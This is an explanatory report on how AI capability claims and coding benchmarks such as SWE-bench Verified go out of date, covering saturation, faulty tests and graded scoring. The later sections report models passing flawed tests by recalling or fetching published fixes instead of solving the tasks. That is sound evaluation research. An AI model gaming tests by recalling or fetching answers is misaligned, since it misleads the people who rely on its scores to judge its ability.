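# How long claims about AI capabilities stay true, with coding agents as the main case

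## What a capability claim says and when it stops being true

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system, or AI systems in general, can or cannot do a task, or succeeds at it at a given rate. Such claims appear in research papers, company announcements, newspapers and draft laws. Many of them rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Testers give the same benchmark to different models to compare them, and the results are the scores of those particular models at one date. People often repeat the results without mentioning the date or the model. Because AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, the repeated claim can be wrong within a year even though the original measurement is still sound.

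Coding agents are a good case to study because a computer can check much of their work. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps. It opens a file, edits a function, runs the project's tests, reads the error message and tries again. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (many papers write "scaffold"), carries out the actions and returns the results. The harness includes the tools, prompts, memory handling, step limit and budget.

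### SWE-bench Verified

The main example in this subject is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task starts from an "issue", a problem report that somebody filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer later fixed the problem. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must edit the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something else. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes both kinds of test.

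"Verified" means that software developers screened the tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three of them reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks in the benchmark are mostly small. The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

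On 13 August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the set (166 tasks). On 7 August 2025, it reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim includes the model, the settings, the task, the success rate and the date. The two results above include all five, but the kind of conclusion a reader might have drawn from the 2024 result includes hardly any of them.

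| Part | GPT-4o result | GPT-5 result | "AI cannot fix most software issues" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, version of 13 May 2024 | GPT-5 | "AI" |
| Settings | Agentless, the best of several open-source harnesses; one run | High reasoning effort; a prompt that stressed checking the solution | None |
| Task | All 500 tasks | 477 of the 500 tasks | "Software issues" |
| Success rate | 33.2% | 74.9% | Below half |
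| Date | August 2024 | August 2025 | None |

"GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024" will stay true. "AI cannot fix most software issues" was a fair guess from the same evidence, but by August 2025 it was false, at least for issues like those in the benchmark. It had become false somewhat earlier, since OpenAI's table for GPT-5 also lists older models above 50%, with o3 at 69.1%, o4-mini at 68.1% and GPT-4.1 at 54.6%.

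The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI left out 23 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines and gave GPT-5 a special prompt. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, uses the same two scores and warns that prompts, tools and harnesses changed along with the model, so the 41.7-point gap does not measure the effect of the newer model alone. The old sentence is still false, since GPT-5 would have scored about 71% even if it had failed all 23 missing tasks. But a score of 74.9% does not establish the opposite sentence, "AI can fix most software issues", because the tasks are mostly short repairs from twelve Python projects, a narrow sample of what programmers do.

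Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, although people usually present it as a direct measurement. The inference depends on assumptions about which tasks and settings count, and a claim about "AI" hides those assumptions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate in *Frontier Lag* that 52.5% of abstracts of papers that test language models state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. As a remedy, Iacono proposes what the paper calls dated grammar, which follows the pattern "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C".

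### "Can" and "cannot"

"GPT-4o can fix this issue" means that the model succeeds in at least one setting, so one sound success proves it. "GPT-4o cannot fix this issue" means that the model fails with every harness, prompt and budget, no matter how many attempts it gets. Testers only ever try a few of these settings, and no number of failures in those proves that the model would fail in the rest. "AI cannot fix this issue" is broader still because it covers all models, and readers will often take it to include next year's models as well.

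A model's score in the settings tried can be very different from its score in other settings. In August 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with one called CodeR. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that GPT-4 could barely fix anything.

Chance also affects the results, because an agent does not do the same thing on every run. If it fails all six independent attempts at a task, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

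*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence from performance, so a model's failure at a task does not by itself show that it lacks the competence. Testers call the effort and settings that bring out a model's best performance "elicitation". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI in offensive hacking, concludes that a company's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, since an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get better results from the same model.

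A claim that a coding agent cannot do something can still be useful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats claims that dangerous behaviour is absent as conjectures that must survive severe tests. The same standard seems right for coding. A "cannot" claim deserves more trust when competent people with good harnesses and a large budget have tried hard to disprove it, and little when it comes from one run with default settings.

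A claim that an agent "can" do something may also fail, because the success behind it may turn out to be unsound. The most common worry is contamination, meaning that the model saw the answer in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and companies train their models on text from the internet, so the training data may include the human fix. OpenAI gave this warning when it released SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. If an agent passes by remembering the fix, its success does not show that it can repair code it has never seen. Even a sound success shows only that the agent solved that issue once.

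### Four ways for a claim to expire

The most familiar way for a capability claim to stop being true is for a better model to be released. In June 2025, Sierra published τ²-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests while the customer can also change things. No model in Sierra's publication scored above 49% on the telecom tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But a release can remove a limit in one kind of work and not in a similar one. On the benchmark's airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 62.6%, slightly below the older o3's 64.8%. More recently, in 2026, OpenAI reported that the pass rate of frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given date) on 731 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

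A claim can also stop being true when the settings change but the model does not. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable. SWE-bench's public leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Settings can also get worse. Iacono reports that requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. A true claim about what Fable 5 can do would not have held for a user whose request was rerouted.

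Faulty tests can also distort scores. Agentless with GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the screened version, although the model had not improved. OpenAI had removed tasks that were hard or impossible to solve as written. The screened set also has a higher proportion of easy tasks, but scores rose within each level of difficulty too. In one of the original tasks, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue complained that the library ignored a certain option. The hidden test required a warning with an exact wording, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion that the agent could not see. An agent's failure on that task is no evidence of its skill or lack of it, and the most likely explanation for a pass is that the model had memorized the published fix.

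Lastly, the real task may change while the model, the settings and the test stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating tests over time because organisations migrate databases, change their API formats and update their tool libraries after testing. The agents themselves may also change the work. If a team hands its small repairs to an agent, the issues that still reach people will be the harder ones, and "most of our issues" will no longer refer to the same mix of issues that was measured.

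New models mainly overturn claims that AI cannot do a task, while changes in the real task mainly overturn claims that it can. New settings and faulty tests overturn both kinds. Someone who reads an old "cannot" claim should therefore look first for newer models and better harnesses. Someone about to rely on an old "can" claim should check whether the test answers had leaked and whether the job has changed.

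### Three readings of a task boundary

A task boundary separates the tasks an agent completes at a stated success rate from those it does not. People often leave out the rate, and then "task boundary" can mean the hardest task the agent has ever solved, the hardest it solves half the time, or the hardest it solves reliably. A hypothetical agent that makes five attempts at each of seven tasks shows how much these meanings can differ.

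| Time a skilled person needs | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five attempts | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hardest task the agent has solved takes a person eight hours. Its success rate is 50% on tasks that take a person somewhere between two and four hours, and it succeeds on every attempt only on tasks that take up to 30 minutes. From the same data, an enthusiast could accurately report that the agent can do a day's work, and a sceptic that it can do half an hour's.

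Real agents show a similar spread. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures boundaries by how long a task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the agent's successes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. For GPT-5, the 50% length is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Half the time" is therefore an average over tasks with different odds of success, and a second attempt will help on only some of them. The boundary also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts the lengths 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the agent must operate a computer by sight.

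The choice of reading matters most when an agent succeeds only some of the time. Suppose it solves a task 60% of the time. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The chance of five successes in five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is relevant if somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, and pass^k is relevant if the agent works unattended. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, running each model five times on every task. They found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and that reliability had improved only a little over the period. Neither benchmark tests coding, so the findings may not fully apply to coding agents.

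### How long a claim has to last

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency, two things that "out of date" usually conflates. Model age is the time between a model's release and the appearance of the study that tests it. The GPT-4o result had a model age of 92 days when OpenAI published it; the median was 281 days in 40 studies that Iacono picked for variety. Claim currency is how far a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and settings have changed. A conclusion about, say, how students come to trust a chatbot can stay current even if the study is old, but a ranking or a claim that a model cannot do something can lose its currency with the next release, even if the study is only a few weeks old. Iacono proposes this ordering of conclusions by how long they stay current but has not tested it.

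Most practical decisions depend on whether a capability claim will still be true in six to twelve months. A company that signs a yearly contract for a coding tool will use it through several model releases. A manager who stops hiring junior programmers this autumn because agents can do their work, or keeps hiring because agents cannot, will still feel the effects next year. Rules take even longer to draft and enact, and if a rule names a task as beyond AI, newer models may be able to do that task by the time the rule takes effect.

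It is unclear how fast capabilities will change over such a period. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded in November 2026, based on benchmark scores, that Anthropic had made as much progress in the last year as it would previously have made in roughly two, and METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's reply to this sort of evidence, argues that agents doing real work inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and that task length grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Both may be right, since they measure different work. A claim about what agents can't do on a benchmark could then become false within months, while the limits of what they can do in a particular company's code change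 much more slowly. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of threshold cases in advance and rerunning them when a major new model appears. For a buyer or a manager, past issues from their own projects would be a natural source of these cases.

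## When a benchmark no longer separates the best models

On 30 July 2026, the two leading entries on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of its 500 tasks, and six more had come within 14 tasks of them. The leaderboard ranked these entries, each a model with its harness, from first to eighth. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked task by task whether the results justify such a ranking. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 gave any information about which of the ten was better.

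The researchers then compared each of the top thirty entries with the one directly below it, using a test that counts only the tasks that one entry solved and the other did not. A typical pair differed on 61 tasks. To show a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level, one entry would have had to win about 39 of those 61, a lead of about 17 tasks, but the typical lead was one task. None of the 29 pairs passed the test. These scores therefore don't support the claim that one agent is better than the one ranked just below it. They also don't show that the two are equally good, because a real difference may be too small to detect with 500 tasks.

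### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that models can reach on it in practice. The ceiling may be below 100%, for example because the answer key contains mistakes. If the top models are tied but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

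Stagnation can end when a better kind of model appears. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that began to separate models again after a technical breakthrough. A saturated benchmark has no room for a better model to score higher, so its owners have to change the tasks or the scoring.

Scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear to have stagnated. The leading entries scored 79.2%, but the top ten together solved 449 of the 500 tasks, so the highest achievable score is at least 89.8% if those solutions are correct. The entries that Liu and colleagues analysed date from 2023 to 2025, and a newer model might have clearly beaten them if someone had submitted it.

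Saturation is different from human-level performance, though people often confuse them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because these scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. Confusing the two can lead to large errors. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to "close to 100%" of it in 2025. But in the same report, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025, solved only about 76% and 77% of the tasks.

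A near-perfect score also does not mean that a model has mastered the whole field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The same model scored 3% on the test in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. That test consists of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, and the model has to prove or disprove each one in a formal language on a budget of $300. The 98% score shows that the model can solve very hard problems whose answers mathematicians already know, but solving such problems is only part of what mathematicians do.

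Sometimes the best models are tied because they are about equally good. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players. Stanford HAI reports that the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, while the top four had spanned about 97 points a year earlier. On a chess scale, a 97-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 22-point lead about 53%. The scale has no maximum, so the narrowing cannot come from a ceiling on the score, though a harder test might still show differences between these models.

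### How to measure saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the closeness of the top five models into a number, S, between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the benchmark had contained a different sample of similar tasks. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n tasks, they use:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

In the ordinary formula, α is 1. The researchers set it to 0.5, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen test questions to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated, since their standard errors would be so small.

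The next step divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the standard error of that gap, and the last step converts the result to the scale from 0 to 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. The further apart the scores are, relative to the standard error, the closer S is to 0. The researchers call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

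Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%. The result depends heavily on α:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks the formula assumes | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.4 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Label | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

Both columns have the same models and scores, yet their labels are almost opposite. The right-hand column is labeled "low saturation", but its R of 1.53 is below 1.96, the usual threshold for a significant difference, so the best and fifth-best models could still be equally good.

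The same thing happens with real benchmarks. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the researchers report an S of 0.77. Setting α to 1 lowers S to less than 0.001 for the same scores. The same change lowers S from 0.92 to 0.14 for Math-500, a set of competition problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

Such changes are common. When the researchers moved α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept their label. Most moved to a neighbouring label, although the example above moves by three. The index is therefore a reasonable way to judge which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor way to count how many are saturated.

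It also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. The researchers use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the estimated ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this case as stagnation.

### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

With α at 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count includes stagnated benchmarks, and it would be lower with the ordinary standard error because at least LiveCodeBench and Math-500 would drop out. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure for the share of well-known text benchmarks on which the leading models score close together.

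Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed several properties together, however, age and the number of test questions were most consistently linked to saturation.

The link with size partly follows from the formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller. With top scores of 80% and 76%, S is 0.90 for 500 tasks, 0.72 for 5,000 and 0.35 for 50,000. But larger tests do reveal smaller differences. Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks. This was partly because the entries were much further apart, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%.

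Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after years of use. But the groups also differed in age, and the researchers say only that expert design may help.

Akhtar and colleagues are much firmer about private test sets, whose owners keep the questions secret to prevent contamination. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and their slides list the protective effect of private tests as a myth. Calling it a myth is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a difference at least that large would have come up by chance about 11% of the time, above the usual 5% limit, so the study could not have detected a benefit of secrecy, however large.

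Keeping a math benchmark's problems secret can keep the answers out of training data, but it does not stop models from getting better at mathematics. The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 are not public, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 that Epoch AI uses for testing. Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. The difference was not significant, and a leak would have produced a difference in the other direction. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems.

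The study also does not show how long benchmarks last, because it compares benchmarks of different ages at a single time. An old benchmark in the saturated group may have saturated last year or five years ago. The selection matters too, because requiring up-to-date leaderboards excluded benchmarks that people had stopped using, possibly because they were saturated. To measure lifetimes, somebody would have to follow each benchmark from its release and record when the top models became indistinguishable.

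Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, did this for SWE-bench Verified. In September 2024, a month after its release, the top ten entries were spread over 19.2 points and formed three statistically distinct groups. Since March 2025 they have formed only one or two. The benchmark lost most of its power to rank the leaders within about seven months of its release, well before the GPT-5 result of August 2025.

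### Ties that come from pass/fail scoring

Dong and colleagues argue that many ties come from the scoring, and that the tasks still have room for better results. Most agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed, so the leading agents tie once they all pass. If the task is to make a program faster, for example, an agent that just reaches the target gets the same mark as one that makes the program ten times faster than required.

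The researchers showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where the aim is to score as high as possible. Under the official contest scores, the top ten models fell into three groups. The researchers then rescored the same runs as pass or fail, using the median human contestant as the target. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten merged into one group, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Giving credit for the margin above the target restored the three groups, but giving partial credit for runs below it did not help.

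The usual response to a tie is to make the test harder, but a single target separates only models whose ability is close to it. When the researchers raised the target to the contest winner's score, the leading newer models split into two groups. However, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest, so the target could no longer separate them.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. For a result J, such as a program's speed, they calculate:

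credit = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J_base is a simple starting result and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. An invalid solution scores 0, and the score for each task is capped at 3. If a human expert made a program four times faster, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. The logarithm gives the same credit for every doubling, and the cap stops one extreme result from dominating the average.

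The evidence for graded credit is narrower than the argument for it. The researchers imposed pass/fail marks on ALE-Bench, which does not officially use them, and this created the tie that graded credit then removed. Two other benchmarks in their comparison do officially use pass/fail marks, and neither gained from graded credit. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning contests, graded credit reduced the number of groups from four to three. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the reference result, so there was little extra performance to reward.

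Many coding tasks can only be scored as pass or fail. A bug fix, for example, either produces the required behaviour or does not. The researchers found no quantity suitable for finer grading in a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks, though up to about 10% of the full set could still have one. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, 18 of the 89 tasks measure something such as running time and then convert the result to pass or fail.

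The researchers reran 13 of those tasks with four models, three times each. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. One task asked for a faster program for choosing investments. All three models passed it in every run, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. That difference would matter to someone who needs fast code. With only three runs per task, however, the evidence for ranking the three overall was borderline.

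Graded scores can also reward work that nobody could use. *sudo L7* (2026), a paper on whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, describes a benchmark that calculates partial credit. The benchmark's public leaderboard shows only the strict pass rate, which the paper describes as a deliberate choice. This seems sensible for repairs, because a team cannot release a fix that leaves a main requirement unmet. Graded credit suits tasks measured by speed or accuracy, where more is better.

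Cost can also separate agents with the same pass rate. Dong and colleagues had token counts for six of the ten agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Tokens are the short pieces of text that companies charge by. The agent that used the most tokens per run used 7.3 times as many as the one that used the fewest. For the four agents with known prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

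### How long benchmarks and leaders last

Some benchmarks have gone from very low scores to nearly full marks in little more than a year, and others have lasted longer.

| Benchmark | Change in the best score | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 to September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 92.5% | May 2025 to July 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% to 87.7% | November 2023 to 2025 |
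| Humanity's Last Exam | Up 30 percentage points | One year, as reported in 2026 |

The two scores in each of the first three rows come from different models, and the settings may differ too. The FrontierMath figures, which the technology news site QbitAI reported in September 2026, also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed 7, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to errors in the test.

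Progress on Tier 4 was also uneven. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. Anyone who had assumed that scores would keep rising at a steady rate would have expected the benchmark to last much longer than it did.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted about two years. Its scores in the table are from GPT-4 and Grok 4. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, is saturating more slowly. Its best score rose by 30 points in a year, while the first two benchmarks gained about 90 points in 14 months. When Akhtar and colleagues measured it, the top five models were still 11.4 points apart. The AI Index describes benchmarks both as "saturated in months" and as useful for "only a few years",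 and the table contains examples of each.

The top-ranked model changes even faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Some of these changes may be due to measurement error, since Epoch's estimates have confidence intervals and a new leader may be only slightly ahead.

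### When to retire a benchmark

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks people worry too much about saturation. He argued on Epoch's podcast that a benchmark is useful even if models get full marks on the day it appears, because people then know that AI can do that kind of task. He also pointed out that earlier waves of saturation, around GPT-4 and again with the first reasoning models, led people to write harder tests. He thinks people can keep making new benchmarks as long as they can find tasks they want done that AI fails at after a serious attempt.

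Epoch makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the main point seems right. A saturated benchmark can no longer show that model A is better than model B, but if its tests are sound, high scores on it are strong evidence that the leading models can do tasks like these.

The harder problem is that models improve while a benchmark is being built. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski has been building MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy without seeing the source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he could release it. He can make the tasks harder by choosing larger programs, up to some of the biggest ever written. Burnham advises trying a few sample tasks on current models first and building the full benchmark only if the models fail.

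Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers plan from the start to revise, expand or retire a benchmark once it can no longer statistically separate the leading models. Because scores can stagnate below the ceiling, the plan should also consider how close the leaders are to it. If they are tied well below the ceiling, it makes sense to wait for the next major models or add tasks before giving up on the benchmark, but waiting will not help if they are tied near it. Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will keep separating the best models either, as LiveBench shows.

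A benchmark that cannot rank the leaders may still be useful for other comparisons. Among all 134 SWE-bench Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined, 94% of the tasks separated some entries from others, compared with 33% among the top ten. A company can still use the benchmark to check whether a cheap model has reached the level of last year's leaders.

Scores on a new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the one it replaces. Dong and colleagues looked at the documents that seven AI companies published with 57 of their main models. In a typical document, only about a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous model. Running a few older agents on both benchmarks can make the old and new scores comparable. When the researchers split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half, rerunning three reference agents connected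 the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

Laws and contracts that name a benchmark are harder to fix because, as Akhtar and Reuel note, regulators often cannot update lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. A rule that describes the tasks and specifies who may replace the test, and when, would need fewer amendments than one that sets a required score on a named benchmark.

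## Faulty tests and leaked answers in coding benchmarks

A benchmark score can turn out to be misleading even if no new model has been released, because its tests may be wrong. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take their tests from the code change that originally fixed each problem. A programmer wrote those tests to confirm that one fix worked, and had no reason to make sure they judged other solutions correctly.

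A faulty test can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). For example, a good fix for the scikit-learn issue fails if it words its warning differently from what the hidden test requires. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed.

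Leaked answers also distort scores. They may be in the model's training data (contamination), or an agent may find them during the test, for example by downloading the fix a human wrote. Cutting off the network prevents such downloads but does not remove answers the model learned in training.

False rejections limit how well an honest agent can score. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfectly skilled agent could expect if it knew only what the task tells it. Suppose a share f of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, and the agent passes a share g of those tasks anyway, perhaps by guessing what the tests want. Then:

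ceiling = 1 − f × (1 − g)

False acceptances do not lower this ceiling, but they help weaker agents get close to it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a function. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description had not specified. One such task came from a code change that fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three even though the agent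 was shown only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. For the whole benchmark, the audit supports a minimum of 82 flawed tasks in 500, or 16.4%.

If f is 0.164 and g is 0, the noise ceiling is 83.6%, or 418 tasks. This assumes that an agent can pass all 418, which is fairly safe because o3 consistently solved 362 of them. It also assumes that no agent passes any of the 82 flawed tasks without having seen the answer, which is too strict. OpenAI described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and an agent may happen to choose the function name that the tests expect.

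Scores have since risen far above 83.6%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all with the same simple harness. Opus 5's score means it passed 485 tasks. Unless someone had corrected the tests by then, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it passed all the others.

Memory is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the website-building toolkit Django, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

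OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark, for 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini output details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce. A model that can reproduce a fix when questioned may still have solved the task without using that memory.

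Agents may also have guessed correctly or found the fix during the test. Dan and colleagues note that the project files supplied with SWE-bench tasks once contained later changes, including the fixes. The total score does not separate these effects, so the rise from 80.9% to 97.0% could reflect better programming, better guessing or better recall. It is therefore weak evidence for any claim about how much coding agents improved in 2026.

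### Independent checks

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make OpenAI's competitors, especially open-source models, look better than they are.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to find overly strict tests. Each model read a task's description and tests and judged whether a competent developer's correct fix could fail. The method flagged a task only if both models judged that it could. On 206 tasks whose quality was already known, it caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI had flagged 82. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had not audited 362 of the 500.

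The researchers then had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 failed solutions from the top 30 entries on the public leaderboard, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions through, so for comparison they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. If all the newly passing solutions to flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The true gain is probably smaller, because a solution may be wrong in the part the loosened test no longer checks.

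This study supports OpenAI's finding but is not completely independent of it. The two judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude also loosened the tests. Many of the tasks of known quality came from OpenAI's reviewers.

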